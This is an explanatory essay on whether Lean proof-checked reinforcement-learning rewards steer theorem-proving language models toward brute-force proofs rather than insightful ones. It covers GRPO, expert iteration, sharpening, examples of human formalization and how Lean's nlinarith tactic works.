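# Do proof-checked rewards favor brute-force arguments over insightful ones?

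## Proof-checked rewards, brute force and insight

A proof-checked reward is a training signal for language models that prove mathematical theorems. The model writes a proof, a program called Lean checks it, and the model receives a reward if Lean accepts the proof and nothing otherwise. No human has to grade the proofs, and a fluent proof with a gap in it goes unrewarded. But the reward depends only on whether the proof is valid, so training might push models toward brute-force arguments and away from insightful ones. Brute-force arguments reach their conclusion by calculation, enumeration or automated search and make little use of the problem's structure. Insightful arguments rest on an idea that shows why the theorem holds and that often carries over to other problems.

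In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. If models are going to produce much of the new mathematics, it matters whether people can learn anything from the proofs.

### Lean, Mathlib and tactics

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means people or models can use it to write proofs in enough detail for a machine to check. The underlying idea is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Every entry is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some statement A and the statement that A implies the new entry. Checking such a list requires only comparing symbols, not mathematical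 judgment. Lean uses a richer logic than Hilbert's, called dependent type theory, but its small core program similarly checks a proof step by step and rejects it if any step is invalid.

Proofs at this level of detail are far too long to write by hand, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article in Hilbert's system. Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, Mathlib, saves authors from starting at the axioms. Lean also has tactics, which are commands that generate the low-level steps. Some carry out a single step, such as rw, which replaces one side of a known equation with the other. Others, called automation, search for a proof by themselves. The tactic simp repeatedly applies library facts to simplify an expression, linarith tries to prove a goal by adding up known linear inequalities, nlinarith does the same after multiplying known facts together,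 and grind combines several such methods.

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and someone has to get that statement right. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, but a proof of it will not. In the training described here, the model receives ready-made statements and supplies only the proofs.

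### How the reward works

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets the method out in its plainest form. Training starts from a model that already has some ability to write Lean, usually thanks to supervised fine-tuning (imitation of given examples), and from a collection of theorem statements, each in ordinary language and in Lean. Given a statement x, the model writes a candidate proof y, and the reward is

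R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

The model attempts each theorem several times, and training then adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the average of its group. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes this average as a measure of difficulty, so a failure is penalized more on an easy theorem, where most attempts succeed.

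Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts two. The average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each rejected one scores −0.25. Many versions then rescale these numbers, but the two accepted proofs still get equal scores, though one may be an insightful three-line argument and the other a 300-line case split. Expert iteration, an older scheme that trains a model in rounds on its own accepted proofs, also treats the two alike in its basic form, because passing the checker is the only condition for entering the next round's training data.

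Finer-grained rewards do not necessarily favor insight over brute force either. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* adds a reward for each valid tactic to the reward for the whole proof. A tactic that opens forty cases can earn this reward just as one that introduces the key idea can.

So far the model writes Lean itself. In the other setting in use, the model writes ordinary mathematical prose, which is translated into Lean and then checked. The translation, or formalization, adds a way to fail, because a correct argument earns nothing if the translation fails. Variants differ in what Lean checks. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model solves a problem many times, and Lean checks the majority answer. If verification succeeds, the solutions that reached that answer earn the reward, regardless of their reasoning.

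*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean even less directly. It used Lean once, in advance, to label every step in 10,634 ordinary-language proofs as sound or not, then trained verifiers on the labels. The verifiers read prose without translating it. On four of five benchmarks, they outperformed verifiers trained on human labels. The paper proposes using them as reward models for training provers, and such a reward would still measure correctness.

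### One theorem, two proofs

Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n.

A brute-force proof goes by remainders. Write n = 6q + r, where r is one of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Then n³ − n and r³ − r differ by a multiple of 6, so it is enough to try the six values of r. They give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6, and the proof is complete. In Lean the heart of it takes one tactic:

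```lean
example : ∀ a : ZMod 6, a ^ 3 - a = 0 := by decide
```

Here ZMod 6 is Mathlib's name for arithmetic with remainders on division by 6, and decide makes Lean work through all six cases.

The other proof begins by factoring: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides the product. One can go further. The number of ways to choose 3 things from n + 1 is C(n + 1, 3) = (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6, and therefore

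n³ − n = 6·C(n + 1, 3).

For positive n, the right-hand side is 6 times a count, and a count is a whole number. (At n = 0 the product is 0, and a negative n only flips the sign.) This also explains a pattern that the remainder check leaves unexplained. Dividing the check's six results by 6 gives 0, 0, 1, 4, 10, 20, which are the values of C(r + 1, 3).

The arguments differ in how well they generalize. The product of any k consecutive positive integers, starting at m, equals k!·C(m + k − 1, k), so the same argument shows that k! always divides it. Checking remainders would take 24 cases for four consecutive integers and 3,628,800 for ten, and could not prove the result for all k at once. The argument from evenness and multiples of 3 falls between the two. Four consecutive integers always include a multiple of 2, one of 3 and one of 4, but that alone guarantees only a factor of 12. Getting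 24 requires noticing that two of the integers are even and that only one of those is a multiple of 4.

### Short, elegant, explanatory, readable, easy to formalize

The second proof is not better in every respect. The remainder proof is shorter in Lean, easy to formalize, and quite readable, but it doesn't show why 6 should be the right number.

How easy an argument is to formalize depends as much on the library as on the argument. Mathlib already contains the theorem that k! divides a product of k consecutive natural numbers, so a Lean author can cite it and finish the second proof in a few lines. Without that theorem, the author would first have to build up the theory of binomial coefficients. The argument would be the same, but its formalization would be longer, take more effort and be more likely to fail.

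A proof can be valid without being readable. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Lean code ran to 13 million lines, and Xena's post reports that compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody is going to read all of that code, though mathematicians have studied the ideas behind the theorem for decades.

G. H. Hardy gave a classic description of elegance in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists his six criteria as significance, depth, generality, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. Economy for Hardy means a simple line of argument, not a small number of symbols, and he thought enumerating cases was one of the duller ways to prove anything. By his criteria, the binomial proof does well on generality and inevitability, though neither proof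 is deep.

Explanation is another separate matter, and philosophers have argued about it since Aristotle distinguished demonstrations of a fact from demonstrations of the reason for it. The best-known modern account is Mark Steiner's, from 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, Steiner holds that an explanatory proof relies on a "characterizing property", which singles out an object within a family of similar objects. Replacing that object with another from the family should turn the proof into a proof of a correspondingly different theorem.

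*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) retells one of Steiner's examples, a proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². This is impossible, because the prime factorization of a² has an even number of 2s and that of 2b² has an odd number. The same proof shows that √5 is irrational if 5 replaces 2, but it fails for 9, as it should, since √9 is 3.

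Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, disagrees about where the explanation comes from. On his account, some feature of a theorem strikes us, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or its coverage of many cases at once, and a proof explains the theorem if it draws on a similar feature in the setup of the problem. In his opening example, a coin's chance of landing heads is itself random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If you toss the coin 2,000 times, every possible number of heads, including exactly 1,000, has the same chance of 1/2001.

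One can prove this by integrating by parts repeatedly until almost everything cancels. Or one can imagine that each toss draws another random number between 0 and 1 and counts as heads when that number is below p. The number of heads then depends only on where p ranks among the 2,001 random numbers, and every rank is equally likely. Both proofs are valid, but only the second shows that every number of heads is equally likely because the setup makes every rank equally likely. In a brute-force proof, as Lange describes it, one plugs in everything and calculates, so the proof never identifies the feature responsible for the result.

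Lange also compares two proofs that the product of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6. One argues from evenness and multiples of 3. The other uses induction, verifying 1 × 2 × 3 and then passing from each triple to the next. The induction adapts readily to four consecutive numbers and 24, so it seems to meet Steiner's test, but Lange ranks it lower because it treats the first triple as a special case, while the theorem applies to all triples alike. Other philosophers defend induction as explanatory. Anyone designing a reward for explanation would have to take a side in this dispute or work around it.

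### How mathematicians rate proofs

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) studied what mathematicians mean by such words. They recruited 255 participants through university departments, including 146 doctoral students and 86 faculty members. Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups words whose ratings rise and fall together. Apart from a cluster of negative words that hardly anyone applied to the chosen proof, such as "careless" and "flimsy", the adjectives fell along four independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

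The correlations with "beautiful" are the most useful here. A correlation of 1 would mean that two words always rank proofs in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| insightful | 0.53 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| tedious | −0.24 |
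| ugly | −0.48 |

The figure for "simple" is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a long tradition treats beauty and simplicity as nearly the same thing. "Elegant" and "simple" correlate at only 0.15. "Insightful" belongs largely with the aesthetic words, while proofs were called "explanatory" mostly for being useful, precise and not too intricate. This is in slight tension with Lange's conjecture that explanatory proofs are all beautiful, or at least not ugly, though a weak correlation does not refute it.

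The study's participants were volunteers who each had a different proof in mind, so the results show how mathematicians use the words, not which proofs deserve them. In a second study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 112 mathematicians all rated the same proof, taken from a well-known collection of supposedly perfect proofs. Their ratings varied widely on all four dimensions. One group of 51 found the proof beautiful, while the other 61 gave it low marks for aesthetics.

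Mathematicians agree more when they compare proofs than when they grade them one at a time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues showed 38 mathematicians pairs drawn from nine proofs of a single fact about a cubic equation, and asked which better explained why it holds. When the researchers split the judges at random into halves, the two halves produced almost the same ranking, with an average correlation of 0.947. But two of the nine proofs contained the same argument at different levels of detail, and the judges ranked the version with fewer steps spelled out much higher. So even when the question is carefully framed around explanation, the answers depend partly on how a proof is written up.

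Sa and colleagues used the same method for beauty and found lower but substantial agreement, 0.643, across eight proofs. In a companion experiment on equations, British mathematicians and undergraduates both tended to prefer shorter ones. This result fits the old view better than Inglis and Aberdein's survey does. But the number of characters in an equation is a crude measure of simplicity, and we can learn little about proofs from it.

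A computer can measure two of the five properties, length and ease of formalization, without help. Length can be counted in lines, characters or steps. Ease of formalization can be measured by the size of the Lean file and the share of attempts that succeed, though both depend on the version of Mathlib and on the author or model. Readability can be measured by giving readers a comprehension test. Elegance and explanatory power have no such test. The best available evidence for them is a ranking by people who know the subject, which holds only for the proofs they compared.

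Asking readers whether they understood a proof is a poor way to measure either. *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (Kinnear and Inglis, 2025) found that how attractive undergraduates found a proof correlated moderately with their own sense of having understood it, but hardly at all with their scores on two tests of understanding.

### Calculations that rest on an idea

Brute force and insight are also not clean opposites, because a calculation may rest on a good idea. Lange himself gives an example. Writing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad forward and then backward gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Checking all sixteen confirms this but doesn't show why. But the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d, and routine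 algebra shows that the six-digit number equals 1221(91a + 10d). This is divisible by 37 because 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. Lange counts this as an explanation, although nearly every line of it is calculation. He allows more generally that a brute-force proof can explain a theorem whose striking feature is its unity, provided the calculation treats all the cases alike.

The remainder proof for n³ − n also contains an idea, that checking six remainders settles the question for every integer. In some cases this idea proves more than factoring alone. For example, n⁵ − n is always divisible by 30, and checking all thirty remainders proves it without any new idea. Factoring it as (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1) shows that it is divisible by 6, but divisibility by 5 needs a further argument.

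Checking sixteen numbers one by one is still different from seeing that their digits are evenly spaced, but the amount of calculation in a proof is a poor guide to how much insight went into it. In a Lean version of the keypad proof, the choice of a, a + d and a + 2d might take up a single line, followed by a call to an algebra tactic.

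## How a reward that ignores style can still change it

A proof-checked reward scores all accepted proofs alike, but it can still favor one style of argument if Lean accepts attempts in that style more often. Proofs in that style then make up more of what the model learns from, so it writes more of them.

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Arguments for the same theorem differ in formalization cost, meaning the length, effort and risk of failure involved in putting them into Lean.
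2. The more an argument costs to formalize, the less likely an attempt at it is to end in a proof that Lean accepts.
3. Training raises the probability of whatever Lean accepts.

The two proofs about n³ − n already illustrate the first.

The second needs more care, because the reward doesn't measure effort. A proof that is laborious to write but certain to compile earns the full reward. Extra effort matters when it brings more chances to fail. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, a proof of 10 steps compiles 82% of the time and a proof of 60 steps only 30%. Time limits have a similar effect. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gave Lean 15 seconds in its training runs, so a correct proof that took longer to check would earn nothing. Such a limit can also hurt brute force, since a search may run out of time. The premises don't establish that brute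 force takes less effort, which depends on the theorem, the library and the model.

The third premise describes what reinforcement learning is designed to do. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the conclusion to existing provers in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*. They argue that rewarding only accepted Lean code teaches a prover to break goals into trivial pieces that automatic tactics can finish, at the expense of the reasoning it is capable of.

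### A model with two styles

Suppose a model can attack a theorem by brute force (A) or by insight (B). It chooses A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. Lean accepts an A attempt with probability p_A and a B attempt with probability p_B. The chance that an attempt earns the reward is then

S = q·p_A + (1 − q)·p_B.

Reinforcement learning changes the model so as to increase S. To see which way this moves q, it helps to work with the logit of q, θ = ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value while q itself stays between 0 and 1. The derivative of q with respect to θ is q(1 − q), and the derivative of S with respect to q is p_A − p_B. Multiplying them gives the policy gradient, the direction and strength of the push on θ:

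dS/dθ = q(1 − q)(p_A − p_B).

The reward contains no term for style, yet q rises whenever Lean accepts brute-force proofs more often than insightful ones. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the model uses both styles equally and shrinks toward zero as either style becomes dominant. GRPO keeps the same sign because subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the expected direction of the update, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as many versions do, changes only the size of the step.

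Expert iteration gives an even simpler rule. If the model learns to imitate its accepted proofs perfectly, its new probability of brute force is brute force's share of the accepted proofs, q·p_A/S. The new probability of insight is (1 − q)·p_B/S. Dividing one by the other, S cancels:

new odds of A = old odds of A × p_A/p_B.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) studies this rule in a more general setting, where a choice may have many options and lead to further choices. Each option's new probability is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. With pass/fail rewards this is Bayes' rule, because the new model picks each option as often as the old model did in its successful attempts. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had already analyzed the same update.

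Suppose 60% of the model's arguments are correct in both styles, but it can formalize 90% of the correct brute-force arguments and only 30% of the correct insightful ones. Then p_A = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and p_B = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The ratio is 3, so the odds of brute force triple every round.

| Rounds of training | Brute force | Insight | Attempts Lean accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 36% |
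| 1 | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 53% |

The acceptance rate rises from 36% to 53%, and a benchmark would correctly score the model as a better prover. But the model's arguments are correct 60% of the time throughout, and all of the improvement comes from choosing the style that is easier to formalize.

The percentages are invented, and a smaller gap between p_A and p_B would change the shares much more slowly. If p_A/p_B were 1.05, brute force would need 68 rounds to reach the share it reaches here in three.

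The formulas are also a simplification. Real proofs mix styles, as the keypad proof does, and p_A and p_B change as training makes the model better at formalizing. If it learned to formalize insightful arguments 90% of the time, the two rates would be equal and the push toward brute force would disappear. But the gap could also widen, because three quarters of the accepted proofs in the first round are brute force, which gives the model three times as much practice at formalizing them. Rewarding individual tactics would also change the calculation, since a failed proof could then earn partial credit. The formulas show which way a pass/fail reward pushes under given acceptance rates, but not what those rates are in practice.

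### When the push vanishes or reverses

Brute force can't prove some theorems. For example, checking remainders can't prove the general result about k!. Suppose that on such problems p_A falls to 0.02 while p_B stays at 0.18. Each round then divides the odds of brute force by 9, so its probability falls from 50% to 10% and then to about 1%. The same reward now favors insight more strongly than it favored brute force before.

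A training set will usually contain problems of both kinds. If the model can tell them apart from their statements, it can learn to use each style where it works, and there is little to worry about. If it instead applies a single habit q everywhere, the acceptance rates that matter are averages over the whole set. With a fraction h of hard problems, brute force averages 0.54 − 0.52h, while insight stays at 0.18. These are equal at h = 0.69, so more than two thirds of the problems would have to be hard for brute force before training favored insight. Real models presumably fall between these extremes, since a prover reads the statement before it starts writing but uses the same weights for every problem.

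The choice of training problems therefore matters. For *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck drew on Lean Workbook, a collection of about 140,000 statements translated automatically from ordinary language. They kept 10,000 that an earlier prover had solved in a search that took a great deal of computation. This filter is sensible because a problem that the model never solves provides no useful signal. But if the earlier prover relied heavily on automation, the filter would also tend to remove problems that call for insight. The paper did not sort its problems by style, so we don't know whether this happened.

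GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed. The group's average is then 1, so every attempt scores 1 − 1 = 0, whatever its style. Suppose a theorem is so easy that Lean accepts 99% of brute-force attempts and 97% of insightful ones, and the model uses both equally often. In about 85% of groups, all eight attempts will succeed, and those groups won't change the model. Expert iteration does keep these proofs for the next round, but it multiplies the odds of brute force by only 1.02.

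A group in which every attempt fails is just as uninformative. Hard problems can therefore favor insightful arguments only if insightful attempts succeed at least occasionally. When both styles fail on a theorem, the reward doesn't reinforce the one that might eventually work.

### The starting model

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning determine q before reinforcement learning begins. If the fine-tuning examples consist mostly of calls to nlinarith and simp, a prover may start reinforcement learning at 90% brute force and stay there. One therefore has to compare a prover's proofs from before and after reinforcement learning to tell whether the reward made them more brute-force.

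In the formulas, the starting point affects how long a change takes but not its direction. At the acceptance rates in the table, a model that begins with only 1% brute force reaches 71% after five rounds. The exception is a style the model never uses, because an option that starts at zero probability stays at zero. Brun and Sun prove that, under mild conditions, repeated updates approach the best performance possible with the options to which the starting model gives some probability.

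The practical problem is finite sampling, not probabilities of exactly zero, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If an insightful argument has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of containing it.

This makes it harder to undo a shift in style. If the model from the table, at 96% brute force after its three rounds, were then given only the hard problems, two more rounds would on average bring brute force down to 75% and then 25%. But in the first of those rounds, 32 attempts per problem would produce an accepted insightful proof for only about one problem in five. A small run might produce very few such proofs, so its outcome would depend on luck.

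### Sharpening

Training can narrow a model's range of proofs even when no style is easier to formalize, because it tends to concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely. This effect is known as sharpening.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* measured this in Lean. He, Fried and Welleck started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a prover that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. They then measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on held-out theorems. Training raised pass@k substantially for k up to 16. But at large k, in tests of up to 512 attempts, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original. It had become more reliable on what it could already do but had lost some of its rarer successes.

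To find out why, they returned to the first 800 training problems and ranked each group of attempts by probability under the starting model. Training usually raised the probability of accepted proofs near the top of the ranking, but almost never raised it for those at the bottom. They call this rank bias. The number of distinct proofs per step also fell throughout the run. The paper cites related work that also found a loss of diversity under expert iteration, so changing the training method may not avoid it.

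The two-style formula predicts none of this, because when p_A = p_B the push on q is zero for every q. He, Fried and Welleck likewise note that nothing in GRPO's objective favors likely proofs, and they suspect the optimizer, which turns scores into weight changes, is the cause. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the effect to sampling instead. A model samples common solutions more often, so they contribute more to each update.

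Suppose a model produces a correct brute-force proof 30% of the time, a correct insightful proof 10% of the time, and a failed proof otherwise. Each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score. The gradient on the score of a correct proof is its probability times the overall failure rate, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for brute force and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for insight. Both kinds of correct proof become more likely as failures become less likely, but the brute-force score rises faster, so brute force's 3-to-1 lead over insight grows. The two-style formula misses this effect because it treats failure as a chance event within each style, not as a competing outcome. Perfect expert iteration would turn the 30% and 10% into 75% and 25%, which preserves the 3-to-1 ratio.

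*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result in a different theoretical setting. Correct answers that start out more likely have a better chance of being reinforced, and their probability rises more when they are reinforced.

Sharpening can happen even when no correct output starts out more likely than the others. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy problem with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start. By chance, one came up more often in a batch, the update amplified its lead, and the model eventually converged on it. They compare this to repeatedly drawing balls from an urn and adding more of the colors drawn, so that early luck has lasting effects.

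So sharpening favors whatever style is already common. That helps preserve insightful proofs if they are the most common, but if brute force is more common, perhaps because it is easier to formalize, sharpening makes insightful proofs rarer and could eventually stop them from appearing in samples. Easy theorems may contribute more to this effect than the zero scores for all-successful groups suggest. Lochab and colleagues cite a study by Plyusov and colleagues in which easy prompts drove the strongest concentration. A single failure in a group of 32 gives the other 31 attempts a positive score, and most of those will be in the prevailing style.

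Both groups of researchers tried to counteract the effect. He, Fried and Welleck added an "unlikeliness reward", under which the most likely accepted proof in a group earns about 0.75, the least likely earns close to 1, and failed proofs still earn nothing. With this reward and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model solved 8,023 of the 9,600 training theorems in one pass, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the starting model. The stronger penalty alone gave little improvement over the starting model at large k.

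Lochab and colleagues instead push the model toward giving all correct solutions equal probability. They tested this on competition problems outside Lean. Across three models, average pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO, while average pass@1 changed little for two models and fell by 2 points for the third. Correct solutions to the same problem also had fewer expressions in common.

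Neither remedy rewards insight. An unlikeliness reward helps insightful proofs only where they are rare, and it would also help proofs that use a peculiar case split. It may favor long-winded proofs too, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and generally falls with length.

### Evidence from existing provers

Liang and colleagues support their diagnosis with a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to break the problem into lemmas. It produced a plan to prove that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), which makes f a linear function cx + f(0), and then show that c must be 0 or 2. They also sampled three attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover with 671 billion parameters.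 It substituted many values into the equation and passed the resulting identities to tactics such as linarith and omega (an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic).

The contrast fits the selection argument, but it is weak evidence that the reward is responsible. It involves three attempts at one problem, and the two models had different jobs. Gemini's prompt even included an instruction to avoid trivial case splits. The comparison also left out the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from before reinforcement learning.

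Their second test does compare a prover with the model it came from. Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B scored 78.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in ordinary language, against 83.6% for its base model. On the harder 2024 AIME, an American competition, it scored 11.0% in a single attempt, against 16.7% for the base model. The model apparently lost some general ability by specializing in Lean. But the scores measure correct answers, not the style of the reasoning, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of fine-tuning on Lean code.

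The failures of Liang and colleagues' system are more informative about the second premise. In this system, a general model proposes lemmas and a prover gets up to 128 attempts at each. The system solved five non-geometry olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. On many of the others, the general model found a plausible strategy but the prover could not prove the key lemmas. When the researchers proved those lemmas by hand or assumed them in Lean, the system solved significantly more problems. A pass/fail reward would have given all of those strategies zero.

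Liang and colleagues also observe that mass substitution works on simple benchmarks but fails on olympiad problems, much like the reversal in the two-style model. *Reap* (2026), a study of a much smaller prover, reports better use of auxiliary lemmas after reinforcement learning with search, which suggests that training can lead to more direct proofs.

### Formalization cost also steers people

Mathematicians who formalize proofs by hand face similar difficulties, which have changed which proofs they choose. One example is the prime number theorem, which states that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/ln x, with the ratio of the two tending to 1 as x grows. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896 using complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. In 1948 Selberg and Erdős found proofs that don't use complex analysis. Mathematicians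 call these proofs elementary because they avoid advanced theory, though they are harder to follow.

The first formalization used Selberg's proof. Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006), in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, explain that the libraries in the proof assistant Isabelle at the time had only a minimal theory of complex numbers and almost no theory of integration. They therefore replaced even the textbook's small uses of integrals. For example, one would normally show that the sum of 1/n² converges by comparing it with an integral, but they used the inequality 1/n² ≤ 1/(n − 1) − 1/n for n ≥ 2. When the right-hand side is summed, neighboring terms cancel.

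The result took a lot of work. The last five pages of the textbook proof became about 4,000 lines, mostly because Avigad and colleagues had to spell out routine calculations with inequalities. They admit that they had no idea how long it would have taken to build the complex analysis instead.

Harrison developed the complex analysis in another proof assistant, HOL Light, as far as Cauchy's integral formula, a central theorem of the subject, and then used it to formalize a short analytic proof by Donald Newman. Harrison (2009), in *Formalizing an analytic proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, calls Newman's proof "direct, modern and elegant" by comparison with the elementary argument. Isabelle later got its own analytic version in *Prime Number Theorem*, an entry in its archive of formal proofs that essentially follows Newman. *Nine Chapters of Analytic Number Theory in Isabelle/HOL* credits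 Harrison's library, which others had ported to Isabelle, with making such work possible. The library had made the analytic proof practical in the same proof assistant where Avigad and colleagues had avoided it.

Many mathematicians admire Selberg's proof, which rests on a striking identity, so it isn't brute force. Harrison gives a clearer example in an extended abstract on the same project. Points on an elliptic curve can be added, and one has to prove that (P + Q) + R = P + (Q + R). Théry and Hanrot formalized this with algebraic computations so large that they were barely feasible. A colleague of Harrison's preferred a conceptual proof that he thought gave the real reason for the result, but it required algebraic geometry that Harrison thought was many years from being formalized. Harrison found it "slightly depressing" that people might have to formalize "hacky" proofs because too few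 of them were building general theory.

People can respond to this by building the theory, as Harrison did, and accept years of work before it becomes useful. A model that receives one theorem at a time and is rewarded only for proving it has no incentive to do this. Unless the training setup lets it save and reuse lemmas, a general theory it develops for one problem won't be available for the next.

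The effort of formalizing a proof does not always push people toward worse proofs. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing. One part of her proof relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team found a more direct argument for the same claim.

Macbeth (2024), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, argues that brute force can be the more elegant choice. Her best example is the Kochen–Specker theorem from quantum mechanics, which states that one cannot color the nonzero vectors in three-dimensional space red and green so that any three at right angles to one another include exactly one green. Asher Peres proved this using only 33 vectors. He used symmetry to fix the colors of several of them, then followed a chain of forced choices to a contradiction. Harrison's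 formal version tries both colors for a vector, works out everything that follows, and repeats until every branch ends in a contradiction. Macbeth thinks this version is easier to grasp and that the symmetry argument mainly served to make the search short enough for a person to carry out.

She also finds that formalizing mathematics encourages abstraction. One step in a textbook proof of the Lax–Milgram theorem, a standard tool for differential equations, takes a paragraph of estimates. The same step takes one line in Mathlib, because someone had already developed a general theory of functions that shrink distances by at most a fixed factor. He wrote it while formalizing a different theorem, after noticing that the argument applied far more widely. Once that theory was in the library, the more abstract proof also took less work.

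## Inequalities proved by automated search

Lean's nlinarith tactic can prove many inequalities in a single line, so inequalities are a natural place to check whether proof-checked rewards favor brute force. But when the whole proof is one call to nlinarith, it isn't obvious how much of the mathematics came from the model and how much from the tactic.

### How nlinarith works

nlinarith extends linarith, which handles linear inequalities by contradiction. As Mathlib's *linarith* documentation explains, linarith assumes the opposite of the goal, adds this to the known facts, and rearranges each fact into the form t < 0, t ≤ 0 or t = 0. It then looks for whole-number multipliers that make the left-hand sides cancel, so that their weighted sum is exactly 0. If one of the facts in the sum is a strict inequality, the sum must also be less than 0. That is impossible, so the original goal holds.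 The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, does the searching. Lean checks the sum afterwards, so an error in the search can't produce a false theorem.

nlinarith takes two steps before this search:

1. For every square in the facts or the goal, it adds the fact that the square is at least 0.
2. It multiplies every pair of facts, including the negated goal, and adds the products. It does not go on to multiply the products.

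The search then treats a², ab and every other such term as a separate variable, which makes the problem linear. The user can also supply extra facts, or hints, in square brackets after the tactic's name. For example, one can prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca for all real numbers a, b and c by calling nlinarith with three hints, which state that the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a are at least 0.

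The negated goal is a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca < 0. The hints, with signs reversed to fit the required form, are −(a − b)² ≤ 0, −(b − c)² ≤ 0 and −(c − a)² ≤ 0. The search takes the negated goal twice and each hint once and adds them up. The left-hand sides cancel, because twice a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca is identical to the sum of the three squares, so the total is 0. But the doubled goal is negative and the hints are at most 0, so the total would also have to be negative, which is impossible.

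If a model wrote this proof, it would supply the three hints, and the tactic would find the multipliers 2, 1, 1, 1 and do the algebra. The hints contain the whole idea here, since a textbook would prove the inequality with the same identity and the tactic didn't need the products it forms.

On harder problems the products matter, and there are many of them. Counting each fact paired with itself, 10 facts give 55 products and 30 facts give 465. The tactic can then find proofs that nobody would think of. Dvořák (2023), in *Why does nlinarith succeed?*, asked other Lean users why it proves 2x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0 without hints but fails on x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0, which is just (x − 3)² ≥ 0. Mario Carneiro extracted the tactic's reasoning for the first inequality. Writing P for 2x² − 6x + 9 and assuming P < 0, it had found that

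−81 + 18P − 4x⁴ + 4x²P − P² = 0,

although no term on the left can be positive and the first is negative. A person would complete the square and get 2(x − 3/2)² + 9/2. Dvořák tried several variations and still couldn't predict when the tactic would succeed.

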